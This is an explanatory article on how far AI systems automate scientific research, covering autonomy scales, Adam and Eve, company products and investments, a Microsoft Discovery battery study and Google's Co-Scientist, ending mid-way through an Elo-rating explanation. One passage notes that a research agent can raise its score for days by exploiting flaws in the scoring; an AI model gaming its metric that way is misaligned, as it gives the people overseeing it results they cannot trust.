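# The automation of scientific research by large technology companies, from AI-assisted to fully automated discovery

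## What counts as AI-assisted and what counts as fully automated research

Automating scientific research means using machines to do work that scientists would otherwise do, such as reading the literature, proposing explanations, running experiments and analysing data. Computer programs have done parts of this work since the 1960s. In the 2020s, large language models (LLMs), the kind of artificial intelligence (AI) behind chatbots, made it possible to use one general system for many different research tasks. Large technology companies began building such systems for outside scientists and for their own laboratories, and some of these companies want to automate research completely.

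In *AI-assisted research*, people direct the work and AI does bounded tasks. In *fully automated research*, AI does every step, from choosing the question to accepting the result, without human intervention. Most existing systems fall between the two. Experts often classify the same system quite differently, partly because "automated" can describe one part of a project or all of it.

### Five steps of research

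A simple way to judge how far a system automates research is to split the work into five steps and ask who did each one. The steps are choosing the question, forming a hypothesis (a proposed answer that a test could show to be wrong), running the test, judging the result, and taking responsibility for it afterwards. A biologist might ask which gene allows yeast to make a certain nutrient, suspect a particular gene, grow yeast that lacks it, decide whether the difference in growth is real, and sign the paper. If the claim later proves wrong, that biologist has to explain and correct it. Each of the six cases below includes an account of who did each step.

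Other divisions are finer. *From Automation to Autonomy* (Zheng, Deng and colleagues, 2025) uses six stages, from observation to the refinement of a hypothesis. Ross King, of the University of Cambridge and Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, led the team that built the first robot scientists. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026), the source of much of the vocabulary below, he wants the record of a discovery to show, among other things, who picked the problem, who supplied the key hypothesis, who dealt with experimental failures and who interpreted the data.

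Nobody can yet hand the fifth step, taking responsibility for the result, to a machine. King points out that an AI system cannot lose a professional licence, accept legal liability or compensate the people it has harmed. Responsibility therefore stays with people and institutions, and for the same reason scientific publishers generally do not accept AI systems as authors. So the definition of fully automated research ends with accepting the result.

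It is harder to say which people are responsible, because the company that trained a model may know of a flaw that its user cannot see. King also warns that an approver who lacks the time or competence to check the work can create an illusion of accountability.

### DENDRAL, Adam and Eve

A Stanford University team under the Nobel laureate Joshua Lederberg developed DENDRAL, the first AI program for a problem of scientific reasoning, in the 1960s and 1970s. DENDRAL used chemical knowledge to search for molecular structures that would explain data from mass spectrometers, instruments that break up molecules and weigh the fragments. A companion program, Meta-DENDRAL, inferred new rules for DENDRAL to use from known structures and their spectra, but neither program could run an experiment.

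Adam was a robotic laboratory that King's team started up at Aberystwyth University in Wales at the end of 2005. *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* (Sparkes, Aubrey and colleagues, 2010) describes how it worked. Its research was on baker's yeast. Biologists knew that yeast contained certain enzymes, the proteins that speed up chemical reactions in a cell, but did not know which genes encoded them.

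Adam's software used a logical model of yeast metabolism to identify these "orphan" enzymes. It looked up the genes that encode each enzyme in other organisms, then searched the yeast genome for similar sequences. Every match became a hypothesis that a particular yeast gene encodes a particular enzyme. The software then used the model to deduce which nutrients should affect the growth of yeast without that gene. Robots grew the altered yeast and normal yeast, with and without those nutrients, and statistical software compared the growth curves to confirm or reject the hypothesis. The finding could then be added to the model to start another cycle.

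In such a cycle, called a *closed loop*, the system uses the results of one experiment to choose the next without a person deciding. *The future of fundamental science led by generative closed-loop artificial intelligence* draws the line at whether the next round needs a human to start it. A robot that works through a fixed list of experiments overnight is automated, but it has no closed loop.

Adam generated 20 hypotheses about the genes behind 13 orphan enzymes, and its experiments confirmed 12 of them. Sparkes and colleagues checked three of the 12 by hand with conventional experiments and found support for six more in the existing literature. They also report a mistake in which Adam's tests appeared to show that one gene encoded the enzyme glutaminase. That gene also helps regulate metabolism, which could explain the same growth pattern, but Adam's model did not include that kind of regulation,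 so the software could not evaluate the alternative. People had to catch the problem because the experiment had run correctly and the statistics were sound.

Across the five steps, people chose the question, Adam's software formed the hypotheses, and its robots ran the tests while staff supplied yeast strains and consumables. The software judged the results, and people checked some of them afterwards. The human authors took responsibility for the published claims. An outside account, *A review of active learning approaches to experimental design*, likewise reports no human intervention inside Adam's loop beyond maintenance and supplies.

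People disputed from the start whether this made Adam a scientist, and some critics preferred the term "laboratory assistant". Sparkes and colleagues conceded that their robots were not independent workers, but replied that laboratory assistants do not generally form hypotheses or decide how to test them. In *Nobel Turing Challenge*, the systems biologist Hiroaki Kitano (2021) called Adam and its successor "highly automated, but not autonomous", because people had designed both the problem and the process in detail. King calls Adam the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge autonomously. The two descriptions are compatible if King is referring to what Adam did within the research loop and Kitano to who chose the loop.

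The successor was Eve, which the same team started up in 2009 to look for drugs. *Cheaper faster drug development validated by the repositioning of drugs* (Williams, Bilsland and colleagues, 2015) describes three modes of operation. Eve first tested a random part of its chemical library for compounds that acted on a target, such as an enzyme that a parasite needs. It then retested the promising ones at several concentrations to rule out false positives. In the third mode, it fitted a statistical model that predicts a compound's activity from its chemical structure, used the model to choose the next batch of 64 compounds, tested them and refitted the model. Each batch included both compounds with high predicted activity and compounds whose predictions were uncertain, because testing only the first kind would leave much of the library unexplored.

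Eve's best-known finding is that TNP-470, a compound that researchers had investigated as a cancer drug, strongly inhibits an enzyme in one of the parasites that cause malaria. The parasite's enzyme was about a thousand times more sensitive to it than the human version. Eve made this finding in its first two modes, by screening about 1,600 approved drugs and confirming the hits. It did not use the learning loop, which is the part of Eve that resembles a scientist. People had also chosen the target and engineered the yeast strains used in the tests, which took about a month of work per test.

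### Agents and scaffolds

Adam and Eve each ran on software that specialists had written for one kind of experiment. Today's systems mostly use a general language model as an *agent*, an AI model that receives a goal and tools and then plans and carries out many steps by itself. For example, a model given a data set, a place to run code and the instruction to find out why one group of patients did worse can write an analysis, read the error message if the code fails, fix the code, and use the output to decide what to try next. The same model is not acting as an agent when it only answers a question about statistics as a chatbot.

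The model alone cannot do this, since it only produces output such as text. The *scaffold* is the software around the model that gives it memory, tools and a working procedure. It runs the code the model writes, feeds the results back to the model and keeps notes that would otherwise be lost. A scaffold may also split the job among several copies of a model, with one planning, one coding and one criticising. Because scaffolds differ, two systems with the same model can perform very differently. A person who writes a detailed scaffold has also already made some of the scientific decisions.

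*Quo Vadis?* (2026) distinguishes agents from assistants by the agents' greater autonomy and longer tasks, and adds that current "AI scientists" still work under human supervision. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) observe that search, memory and self-criticism help an agent explore but do not guarantee that anyone has independently checked a claim.

The survey by Ding and colleagues covers 24 working research systems, mostly for computational work, and nine of these had a closed loop. In seven of the nine, an internal signal such as a benchmark score or an automated reviewer determined the next step. Ding and colleagues call these loops mechanical. The eighth system's team said it had a loop but released no evidence of how the feedback worked. Only the ninth, CAMEO, a 2020 materials platform that predates LLM agents, used physical measurements to choose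 its next experiment. A closed loop therefore does not mean that results have been checked against physical measurements, and an agent can improve its score for days by exploiting a flaw in the scoring.

### King's categories and levels

King sorts scientific AI systems into four overlapping classes:

- An *AI scientific assistant* supports particular activities, such as literature search or data analysis, under close human direction.
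- An *agentic scientific system* plans and carries out multi-step research on a computer. It may produce a whole paper without ever touching the physical world.
- A *self-driving laboratory* chooses, runs and analyses physical experiments within a set domain, usually to optimise something. Eve was the prototype.
- An *AI scientist* joins up the whole cycle. It draws on existing knowledge to form hypotheses, designs and runs experiments (physical or computational), interprets them and revises its hypotheses or theories.

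A self-driving laboratory can find the best recipe for a catalyst without explaining why it works. An AI scientist would propose an explanation and choose an experiment to test it against a rival explanation, as Adam did. Despite its name, King classes The AI Scientist, a system from the company Sakana AI that writes machine-learning papers, as an agentic system. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is not an AI scientist either, because people give it the problem, the form of the input and the measure of success. King lists prediction among the jobs of an assistant.

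The classes describe what kind of thing a system is. For how much people intervene, King has a separate scale with six levels.

| Level | What the system does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0: No scientific autonomy | Performs only the calculations, searches or conversions that someone requests | Formulate the question, hypotheses, experiments and conclusions |
| 1: Task autonomy | Does one bounded task, such as analysing data or retrieving papers | Define the task, provide the inputs, interpret the result |
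| 2: Workflow autonomy | Links several tasks and may propose hypotheses or experiments | Control the programme and step in repeatedly to select, approve or pass on information |
| 3: Closed-loop autonomy | Chooses and runs experiments, analyses them and updates a model, within a fixed question and a fixed range of experiments | Set the objective, the available actions and the boundaries |
| 4: Research-programme autonomy | Frames subsidiary questions, forms hypotheses, designs and runs experiments, combines the results and reports conclusions within a broad domain | Set high-level goals, resources, ethical limits and review points |
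| 5: Open-ended scientific autonomy | Identifies important problems, creates new concepts and methods, and carries out long programmes | Do not intervene in the process of discovery |

By these definitions, Adam is at level 3. At level 4 the machine generates some of the questions, and at level 5 it also judges which questions matter. King would still keep a level 5 system within human objectives, the law, and limits on safety and resources, so it could generate its own scientific questions without having authority over its own purposes.

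The levels measure only how much people intervene, so a level 3 system may make an important discovery while a level 5 system produces trivial or incorrect work. If a laboratory tells a robot to search a fixed set of ingredients for a better battery material, people have made most of the interesting choices, but the material it finds could still change an industry. Another system might choose its own questions and answer none that matter. King therefore wants a system's capability, scope, error rate, risk and the importance of its discoveries to be reported separately. A very capable system may also operate at a low level because its operator chooses to supervise it closely for safety or legal reasons.

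Anyone who assigns a level should base it on observed interventions, "not marketing descriptions", and weigh each intervention by its scientific importance. Supplying the decisive idea, or having an expert repair the system's reasoning behind the scenes, counts for far more than replacing a bottle of reagent. This advice is sound but hard for outsiders to follow, because it requires a log of what people did, which the developer usually holds.

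The upper levels correspond to a public goal that researchers have set themselves, the Nobel Turing Challenge, which grew out of a workshop in London in February 2020. In Kitano's published version, the goal is to develop AI scientists that can carry out research autonomously, make major discoveries and win a Nobel Prize by 2050. The prize symbolizes the size of the discovery. Kitano also requires that the machine choose its research topics strategically and explain the value and reasoning of its work to others. King would require the system to contribute the decisive idea itself, produce a result that survives independent checking, and do the same on other problems.

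King, who has spent two decades on this project and is hardly a neutral judge, thinks that progress is "ahead of schedule". But according to the same article, no existing system matches the breadth and open-ended autonomy of a first-rate human scientist, and present systems rarely decide for themselves which problems are important. Most of the progress has been in the middle steps of research.

### A second scale, and one system with two ratings

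The survey *AutoResearch AI* (May 2026) has its own five-level scale, which sorts systems by who controls the workflow, who executes the tasks, who has the authority to validate results and who bears scientific responsibility.

| Level | Who controls the workflow | Who executes the tasks | Who validates the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0: Human only | People | People, with ordinary digital tools | People |
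| L1: Human-led, AI-assisted | People | People, with AI help in searching, summarising, drafting and light analysis | People |
| L2: Human-verified, AI-executed | People set the agenda and decide which lines of work continue | AI does substantial parts, sometimes a whole pipeline | People |
| L3: AI-led, human-assisted | AI, under general supervision | AI | AI as a matter of routine, with people stepping in when something looks doubtful |
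| L4: AI-autonomous | AI | AI | AI, subject to institutional oversight and later audit |

People remain responsible at L1 and L2, and even an L4 system would remain accountable to human institutions. The important boundary is between L2 and L3. A system crosses it when it can produce scientifically credible work, and reject its own bad work, without a person routinely verifying it, regardless of how long its pipeline is. *AutoResearch AI* finds no mature example of L3.

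A hypothetical example shows how the same project can rank differently on the two scales. An engineer wants a small image-recognition model to make fewer mistakes, and gives an agent the code, a set of test images and a weekend of computing time. The agent writes and runs 300 variations of the training program, uses each score to choose the next variation, and drafts a report on the best one. On Monday the engineer reads the logs, makes sure that no test images leaked into the training data, reruns the best variation and accepts it.

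This is level 3 on King's scale, because the engineer set the objective and boundaries and the agent ran the research loop within them. It is L2 on the AutoResearch scale, because a person still decided whether the result was valid. The ratings differ because King's scale measures how far the machine gets on its own, while the higher AutoResearch levels also require results that people can trust. If the company gave the agent a whole research area and let it frame its own smaller questions for a month, with an engineer checking every result at the end, the system could rise to King's level 4, which allows for human review points. It would stay at L2 on the AutoResearch scale, regardless of how much work it did, as long as someone had to verify its conclusions.

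The five steps clarify who did what in the same case. The engineer chose the question, and the agent formed the hypotheses (each variation is a guess about what will help) and ran the tests. The agent also scored and ranked the candidates, but the engineer judged the winner, and the engineer and the company are accountable for it.

Ratings of real systems vary just as much. *AutoResearch AI* places Sakana's AI Scientist at L2 because people must still assess its papers. Ding and colleagues use another scale and rate it L4, their level for closed loops, but stress that the loop is mechanical. *AI for Science*, the description of a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, places it near the founder end of a spectrum that runs from tool to co-author to founder.

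Sources also disagree about how autonomous robotic laboratories are. *Benchmarking Autonomy in Scientific Experiments* (2026), whose scale is for large shared research facilities, treats "self-driving laboratory" as a synonym for level 5, full autonomy. Its example is A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that makes inorganic materials. King also calls A-Lab a self-driving laboratory, but one that works only within its target domain, which fits level 3 on King's scale. Neither level guarantees correct results, and later scrutiny raised questions about whether A-Lab had correctly identified the materials it made.

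This disagreement comes partly from the scales and partly from the people applying them. When a second coder independently rated ten of the systems in the survey by Ding and colleagues, the two coders agreed on the autonomy level of only half. The second coder had read only the abstracts, which made agreement less likely, but most readers also see only abstracts and announcements.

A single level can also hide large differences between tasks in one project. *ZGCM-1* (2026), which describes a language model for mathematics and search, includes its developers' ratings of AI's role in each task of their work, from L1 to L5. Running experiments and deploying the model reached L4, while designing the model's architecture and learning algorithm was rated L2 and never above L3. These ratings are the contributors' own impressions, but the contributors saw the work. They concluded that autonomy is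 better described for each task than for the whole project.

### "Fully automated" in company announcements

When a company calls a system fully automated, it usually means that the system proposes something, tests it and perhaps writes it up. A person may still have chosen the topic and may still decide whether the result is true. The 2024 paper on The AI Scientist has "fully automated" in its subtitle, yet people supplied the system's topic and a starting code template. In the survey by Ding and colleagues, people had at least one such role in 21 of the 24 systems. King similarly describes Adam's discovery loop as "fully autonomous", which is accurate for the loop itself, although people had chosen the question it investigated.

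These claims need not be dishonest. The middle steps take up much of a researcher's week, and a machine that does them unaided is a considerable achievement. But the words leave out the first steps, which give a project its direction, and the last, which give it credibility. Companies have an obvious interest in readers assuming that the machine does those too. The organisers of the ICML workshop say that "we cannot separate marketing from milestones" without shared definitions.

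OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had built an "automated research intern" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*). The company's definition limits the system to well-defined tasks "under human direction", so by that definition it counts as AI-assisted research despite its name.

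## Which companies are investing, and in what

OpenAI's research intern is one of several systems that AI companies hope will speed up their own work. Other companies sell research systems to outside scientists, and some build or rent robotic laboratories that run physical experiments. The largest companies do more than one of these. Google uses agents to improve its own software and offers similar agents to chemical and drug companies. Its parent company also funds start-ups that may become Google's competitors.

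The table starts with systems for AI research, followed by products for scientists and then laboratories.

| Company | Product or programme | Date | What it automates | Who may use it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Automated research intern | September 2026 | Well-defined research tasks under human direction | OpenAI's own researchers |
| Anthropic | Automated alignment researchers | 2026 | Experiments on making AI models behave as intended | Anthropic's own researchers |
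| Google DeepMind | AlphaEvolve | May 2025 | Writing and scoring algorithms | Google's staff and selected customers |
| Recursive | Automated AI research system | May 2026 | AI experiments, including the choice of the next one | Recursive's own researchers |
| Discovery Loop | Research agents | August 2026 | Machine-learning experiments first, other sciences later | Its own staff; a few companies see early results |
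| Google | Gemini for Science | May 2026 | Hypotheses, computer experiments, literature review | Researchers who register, as Google gradually opens access |
| OpenAI | GPT-Rosalind | September 2026 (end of preview) | Analysis and planning in the life sciences | Organisations that OpenAI approves |
| Anthropic | Claude Science | June 2026 | Data analysis and checking | Scientists, in a beta version |
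| Microsoft | Microsoft Discovery | June 2026 (general release) | Multi-step research and engineering projects | Any organisation; individuals through a preview app |
| Amazon | Amazon Bio Discovery | April 2026 | Antibody design and orders for laboratory tests | Subscribers, after a free trial |
| Ginkgo Bioworks | Ginkgo Cloud Lab | 2026 | Biological experiments | Customers who send in experiments |
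| Nvidia and Eli Lilly | Joint laboratory | January 2026 | Drug discovery with AI models and robotic laboratories | The two companies |
| Lila Sciences | AI Science Factories | 2025 | Experiments in biology, chemistry and materials | Lila and its partners |
| Periodic Labs | Robotic materials laboratory | September 2025 | Making and testing new materials | Periodic's own researchers |

### AI companies' own research

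AI research is easier to automate than most sciences because nearly all of it is done on computers. An agent can change a training program, run it and read the score without waiting for cells to grow. OpenAI wants to move from its AI research intern to a more independent AI researcher by March 2028, and Anthropic uses its Claude models for research on AI safety. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an agent that writes programs and keeps the variants that score best, has sped up part of the training of Google's Gemini models. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote in July 2025 that the company had begun to see its AI systems improve themselves, though slowly, but he did not describe the systems. None of the four companies has disclosed what it spends on automating its own research.

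More is public about the start-ups that large companies fund. Richard Socher, a former chief scientist of the software company Salesforce, founded Recursive Superintelligence in 2026 to pursue recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own more capable successors. It launched in May with $650 million, at a valuation of $4.65 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Recursive Superintelligence raises $650M to build self-improving AI models* (2026). GV, a venture fund owned by Alphabet, Google's parent company, led the investment with the firm Greycroft, and the chip makers Nvidia and AMD also took part.

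Two months later, Recursive signed a multi-year, $410 million agreement to run its research system on Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. The sum is more than three-fifths of what Recursive had raised at launch. In the announcement, Amazon (2026) also reported Recursive's first results, which included beating a record that people had built up over two years on a public leaderboard. The system set records on three benchmarks, including the NanoGPT Speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard in the shortest time. A computer can score such a contest, so these results are good evidence that the system can optimise a given target, but they provide little evidence about whether it could choose a worthwhile target itself.

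Discovery Loop raised even more. Jeff Dean, formerly Google's chief scientist, founded it in August 2026 with three other senior Google researchers, Sanjay Ghemawat, Quoc Le and Oriol Vinyals. In *Our Seed Round*, Dean (2026) announced on 2 December that it had raised $1.2 billion from investors including Alphabet, which therefore has money in two start-ups whose goals overlap with those of its own laboratories. Discovery Loop did not disclose its valuation, but Stanciuc (2026), in *Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop raises a $1.2B seed to automate research*, mentions an August press report of talks at around $10 billion.

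Discovery Loop plans to have agents propose experiments, run them, study the results and try again, with thousands of experiments going at once. It is starting with its own machine-learning work and names better medicines and cheaper solar energy as later targets. Jeff Dean says that the company has already run more than 5,000 automated improvement loops and that its 43 employees are at least ten times as productive per person as teams the founders have seen elsewhere. HedgeCo Insights' *Jeff Dean’s Discovery Loop Raises $1.2 Billion Seed Round* (2026) quotes him as basing the comparison on "various metrics", so it can't be checked. The company has also disclosed little about what it will sell.

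### Research systems for scientists

Google announced Gemini for Science, a set of three prototypes, in May 2026. Kohli and Matias describe them in *Gemini for Science*. Hypothesis Generation builds on Co-Scientist, a group of agents that propose and rank ideas. Computational Discovery writes thousands of variations of a program and scores them in parallel, for instance to improve solar power forecasts. Literature Insights searches papers and arranges their findings in tables for comparison. The researcher supplies the question for each prototype, and none of them runs physical experiments.

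Google Cloud offers companies some of the underlying systems. The chemical company BASF uses AlphaEvolve to optimise its supply chains, and the payments company Klarna uses it to improve machine-learning models. Neither use is scientific discovery in the usual sense. Because customers can use the same agent for scientific research or ordinary business tasks, it is hard to say how much of Google's investment is for science.

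In January 2026, OpenAI released Prism, a free tool for writing and revising papers. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Debuts New Tool for Scientists in Push for AI Discovery* (2026) describes it as part of a larger effort to make ChatGPT an aide for scientists. By April, the company was splitting up its OpenAI for Science division among other research teams and moving Prism into Codex, its coding product, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI loses three executives in one swoop*. The division's head, Kevin Weil, left.

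OpenAI kept selling to scientists, however. GPT-Rosalind, its model for the life sciences, left research preview in September, and published prices took effect in October. OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* reports modest gains over GPT-5.5, a general model. GPT-Rosalind scored 27.5 percent against 25.1 on the company's own medicinal chemistry test, and 63.2 percent against 55.8 on a test about troubleshooting and improving real laboratory procedures. Customers include the drug maker Novo Nordisk, which uses the model to analyse data and test hypotheses.

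Anthropic entered the market in October 2025 with Claude for Life Sciences, which connects its models to common laboratory software. Claude Science followed in June 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is now available* (2026) presents it as a single app for the tools researchers use most, with outputs they can audit. Agents run the analysis. A separate reviewer agent checks citations and mathematics and may catch many errors, but this is not an independent check.

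Amazon has concentrated on drug discovery. Many AI models can now propose or evaluate antibodies, the proteins the immune system uses to recognise its targets, but biologists often lack the programming skills to run them. An agent in Amazon Bio Discovery helps scientists pick models, combine them into a procedure and select the best candidates. Scientists can then order tests from partner laboratories such as Twist Bioscience and Ginkgo Bioworks, and the results return to the application for the next round of design. MediaPost's *Amazon Biopharma Research Debuts With AI Agents* reports that customers get five free experiments before they have to subscribe.

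Amazon's main example is a project with Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York on antibodies for childhood cancers. The agent coordinated several models to design nearly 300,000 molecules, and the team sent the best 100,000 to Twist for testing. Amazon says this took weeks, compared with up to a year by traditional methods, but the comparison excludes laboratory testing. AWS (2026) later reported that 46 molecules were confirmed to attach to the target. Turning such a molecule into a drug can take decades, and faster design does not shorten most of that time. The project's lead physician, Nai-Kong Cheung, recalls that an earlier antibody took 20 years to prove effective and another 13 to reach a form that regulators approved.

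### How Microsoft Discovery divides the work

Microsoft Discovery is a cloud platform on which an organisation sets up agents for its own research. The customer sets the project's goals and connects the agents to its internal data, scientific literature, and simulation and analysis programs. Software called the Discovery Engine coordinates the agents as they look for evidence, form hypotheses, test them by computer and use the results in the next round. The agents can also write laboratory procedures or operate connected instruments under human oversight. Microsoft's description of the preview version lists audit trails and checkpoints among the controls, so that managers can see what the agents did and stop them.

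Early customers include the mining company BHP, which is using the platform to look for better chemicals to extract copper from ore, and the chemical company Syensqo, which is using it to develop fluids that carry heat away during chip manufacture. Microsoft engineers used the platform with software from the company PhysicsX to design a cooling fan for Surface computers, and cut weeks of simulation to days. Microsoft researchers also identified a prototype coolant for data centres in about 200 hours. Most of these accounts come from Microsoft or its customers and give few details of what people contributed.

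The best-documented example is a battery project with Yale University. *Closed-Loop Molecular Design with Calibrated Deference* (Cheng, Broadbent and colleagues, 2026) explains how Discovery helped design a molecule for a flow battery, which stores energy in liquids pumped past electrodes. The researchers wanted a molecule for the negative side that would hold electrons at a more negative voltage than an existing one, to raise the battery's overall voltage. It also had to dissolve well, be practical to make, and take up and release electrons cleanly.

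Microsoft's researchers chose the family of molecules and wrote the design targets. They equipped Discovery with programs that predict voltage and solubility and plan chemical syntheses. They then set up one agent to propose molecules, another to score them, and a third to judge whether chemists could make them. The agents worked through three rounds without supervision and considered 17 candidates. Chemists reviewed the final four and synthesized the one that looked easiest to make.

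During those rounds, the synthesis planner returned a route that started from the wrong kind of molecule, and Discovery did not catch the error. Discovery did correctly identify its voltage predictions as unreliable, partly by luck, and stopped using them to reject candidates. The researchers' instructions included a rough measured voltage for comparison, apparently without its minus sign, so the prediction error appeared to be about 2.7 volts, more than twice its real size.

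When the Yale team tested the new molecule, its voltage was 130 millivolts more negative than the existing one's. But it released its electrons in two steps instead of one, a sign of poor reversibility that none of the programs could have predicted. The researchers gave Discovery the measurements and a chemist's assessment of them. It proposed three explanations and nine follow-up experiments, and people carried out the three experiments it ranked highest.

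Replacing the potassium in the solution with lithium or sodium changed the pattern, while changing the measurement speed had little effect. This suggested that potassium ions were pairing with the molecule's phosphonate group. Discovery had recommended a sulfonate group instead, which should attract potassium less strongly, and the chemists made that version. The new version released its electrons in a single step at low concentration and kept 90 millivolts of the improvement.

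The redesigned molecule still has serious drawbacks. It is only about a ninth as soluble in the alkaline solution as the existing molecule, and a flow battery's capacity for a given volume depends directly on how much dissolves. The researchers had allowed Discovery to give up some solubility, but this loss would reduce the stored energy far more than the extra voltage would increase it. One measure of reversibility rose from 0.18 to 0.38 after the redesign but stayed below the existing molecule's 0.52. At higher concentrations a second step appeared again, probably because the molecules clump together. Test cells lost roughly 0.4 to 0.6 percent of their capacity a day, slightly less than the 0.74 percent reported for the existing molecule.

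The chemistry itself has good support. Scientists at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, independently repeated the synthesis and voltage measurements. But they are co-authors and Microsoft funded the study, so no outside group has confirmed the result yet.

Discovery proposed the molecules and most of the explanations, and ran the computer tests. People chose the question, decided which molecules to make, ran all the physical tests, and take responsibility for the paper. Both interpreted the results. This fits level 2 on King's scale, because scientists stepped in repeatedly to select candidates and pass on information. The "closed loop" in the paper's title therefore involved more human intervention than Adam's.

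Microsoft's own descriptions of Discovery vary in the same way. Microsoft says in its general release announcement that Discovery keeps human judgment at the centre of scientific decisions, but the same announcement quotes Pacific Northwest National Laboratory as saying that the AI "orchestrates the entire discovery journey". The laboratory is connecting Discovery to its robots, which could eventually make that description more accurate, but people did the physical work in the Yale project.

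### Robotic laboratories

After an AI agent designs molecules on a computer, someone has to make them. Robotic laboratories can remove this bottleneck, but they are expensive and each handles only certain kinds of experiment, so software companies often rent them instead of building their own. Ginkgo Bioworks, which runs automated biology laboratories, is a testing partner for Amazon. It also has an agreement with Microsoft that will let researchers plan an experiment in Discovery and send it to Ginkgo Cloud Lab.

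Other companies want a laboratory under their own control. Google DeepMind announced an automated materials laboratory in Britain. Nvidia, whose chips run most large AI models, said in January 2026 that it and the drug maker Eli Lilly would together invest up to $1 billion over five years in a joint laboratory in the San Francisco Bay Area. The money covers staff, computing and infrastructure, so the amount for robots alone is unknown.

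Nvidia has also invested in two start-ups that build robotic laboratories. Lila Sciences, which works in biology, chemistry and materials, had raised about $550 million by October 2025. Periodic Labs, whose founders came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, started in September 2025 with $300 million to search for new materials such as superconductors, which carry electricity without resistance. Both companies expect their experiments to produce training data that nobody else has. Failed experiments are useful because journals rarely publish them, so existing training data includes few of them.

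### Chinese programmes

China's cabinet, the State Council, placed science and technology first among the six areas of its "AI Plus" plan in August 2025. Public institutes do much of the work. Shanghai AI Laboratory, for example, has released Intern-S1, a model for scientific data, and InternAgent, a group of agents that covers research from forming a hypothesis to testing it on a computer. Anyone, including foreign laboratories, can download Intern-S1's weights and run the model on their own machines, whereas GPT-Rosalind and Claude Science are available only through the companies that made them. Shanghai AI Laboratory did not disclose its spending on either system when it released them.

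### What the disclosed sums measure

The figures companies have disclosed are not directly comparable. Recursive's $650 million and Discovery Loop's $1.2 billion are investments in whole companies, while Recursive's $410 million is a cloud contract. Google Cloud (2026) has committed $40 million in AI use and cloud credits to researchers in the Genesis Mission, a US government science programme, but these may cost Google less to supply than their listed value. Google, Microsoft and Amazon gave no budgets for their science products when they launched them.

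Total spending on data centres does not show how much companies invest in automating research, because they use the same buildings and chips for many other purposes. These include inference, which means running trained models for users, and cloud services for customers who do no research. The Decoder reports that OpenAI shut down Sora, its video-making app, because it lacked computing capacity. Scientific agents need the same limited capacity as products like Sora, and outsiders cannot see how the company divides it.

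Adding up the published figures would count some money twice. The start-up Recursive takes money from Nvidia and other investors and pays part of it to AWS, which buys chips from Nvidia and other suppliers. The same dollars can then appear as start-up funding, cloud revenue and data-centre spending. Data-centre totals also leave out major costs of laboratory science, such as robots, chemicals and salaries.

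### Why they say they are doing it

Companies most often say they want faster discoveries, especially of drugs and materials. Kohli and Matias argue that scientific knowledge is growing too fast for any individual scientist to grasp it all, and that AI can take over slow tasks so researchers can concentrate on important problems. OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* (2026), which introduced free accounts for academics, also argues that a few companies and rich laboratories should not get all the benefits of advanced AI.

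The companies are also open about wanting customers. Anthropic's head of life sciences, Eric Kauderer-Abrams, told CNBC (2025) that the company wanted Claude to have a substantial share of the world's life-science work, as it already had in coding. Cloud companies are drawn to automated research because it uses so much computing. Jason Bennett of AWS said when announcing the Recursive agreement that self-improving AI creates "a compounding demand for compute", since each experiment leads to another. Microsoft expects users of its standalone app to move to its paid cloud platform as their projects grow.

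Some observers see revenue as the main motive. The Next Web's *Anthropic launches Claude Science, an AI workbench for the lab* (2026) calls the product "a revenue bet ahead of a planned listing" on the stock market. The Decoder explains OpenAI's reorganisation as a shift towards coding and business customers, to regain ground from Anthropic. The pursuit of revenue affects which sciences get attention. Drug discovery has wealthy customers and appears in nearly every company's plans, while fields without such customers have to make do with general tools. Seeking revenue does not make the tools less useful to scientists, and drug companies are unlikely to keep paying for software that never helps.

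Cheaper and more capable models are a further incentive for companies to automate AI research. If agents find a way to train a model in half the time, the company can save the money or use it to train a better model. Some companies also present the work as safety research, arguing that people alone may not be able to study increasingly capable systems fast enough. Recursive says its AI runs experiments on how to improve itself safely. However, its first published results are all about performance, and its stated goal is superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. A system that speeds up research on AI safety can also speed up research on more powerful AI, so the benefit to safety depends on how a company divides the work between the two. Neither Recursive nor the large AI companies have disclosed that division.

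## Google's Co-Scientist: the machine proposes and people test

Co-Scientist, the group of agents behind Google's Hypothesis Generation prototype, proposes and ranks ideas but does not run experiments, so people have to test which of its proposals are true. Google announced it in February 2025 in Gottweis and Natarajan's *Accelerating scientific breakthroughs with an AI co-scientist*. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng et al., *Nature*, May 2026) describes the system and its laboratory results.

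### From a goal to a ranked list

The scientist types a research goal in ordinary language. The goal can include limits, such as which laboratory methods are available, and the scientist can add ideas or criticism as the work goes on. A supervisor agent breaks the goal into tasks and gives them to six specialised agents, all of which run on Google's Gemini models:

1. The Generation agent searches the literature and proposes hypotheses, partly by simulating debates between scientists.
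2. The Proximity agent groups similar hypotheses, so that the system explores a range of ideas and not many versions of one.
3. The Reflection agent acts as a reviewer and checks each hypothesis for correctness, quality and novelty.
4. The Ranking agent compares hypotheses in pairs, often through another simulated debate, and picks a winner each time.
5. The Evolution agent combines and rewrites the leading hypotheses, which then compete again.
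6. The Meta-review agent looks for patterns in the wins and losses, passes them to the other agents and writes the final proposal.

According to Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026), the system spends most of its computation checking hypotheses against papers and databases of proteins and drug-like molecules. Gottweis and colleagues found that giving the Reflection agent a search tool kept out invented hypotheses that seemed novel but were implausible. A new idea may still be false even if a search finds no known facts that contradict it.

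### How pairwise wins become a ranking

The tournament uses Elo ratings, which chess organisations use to rank players. Each hypothesis has a rating, and the winner of a debate takes points from the loser, with more points changing hands if the winner had the lower rating. In the standard chess formula, a player's expected chance of winning is E = 1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)), where d is the opponent's rating minus the player's. The winner gains K × (1 − E) points, where the constant K sets how far one result can move the ratings.

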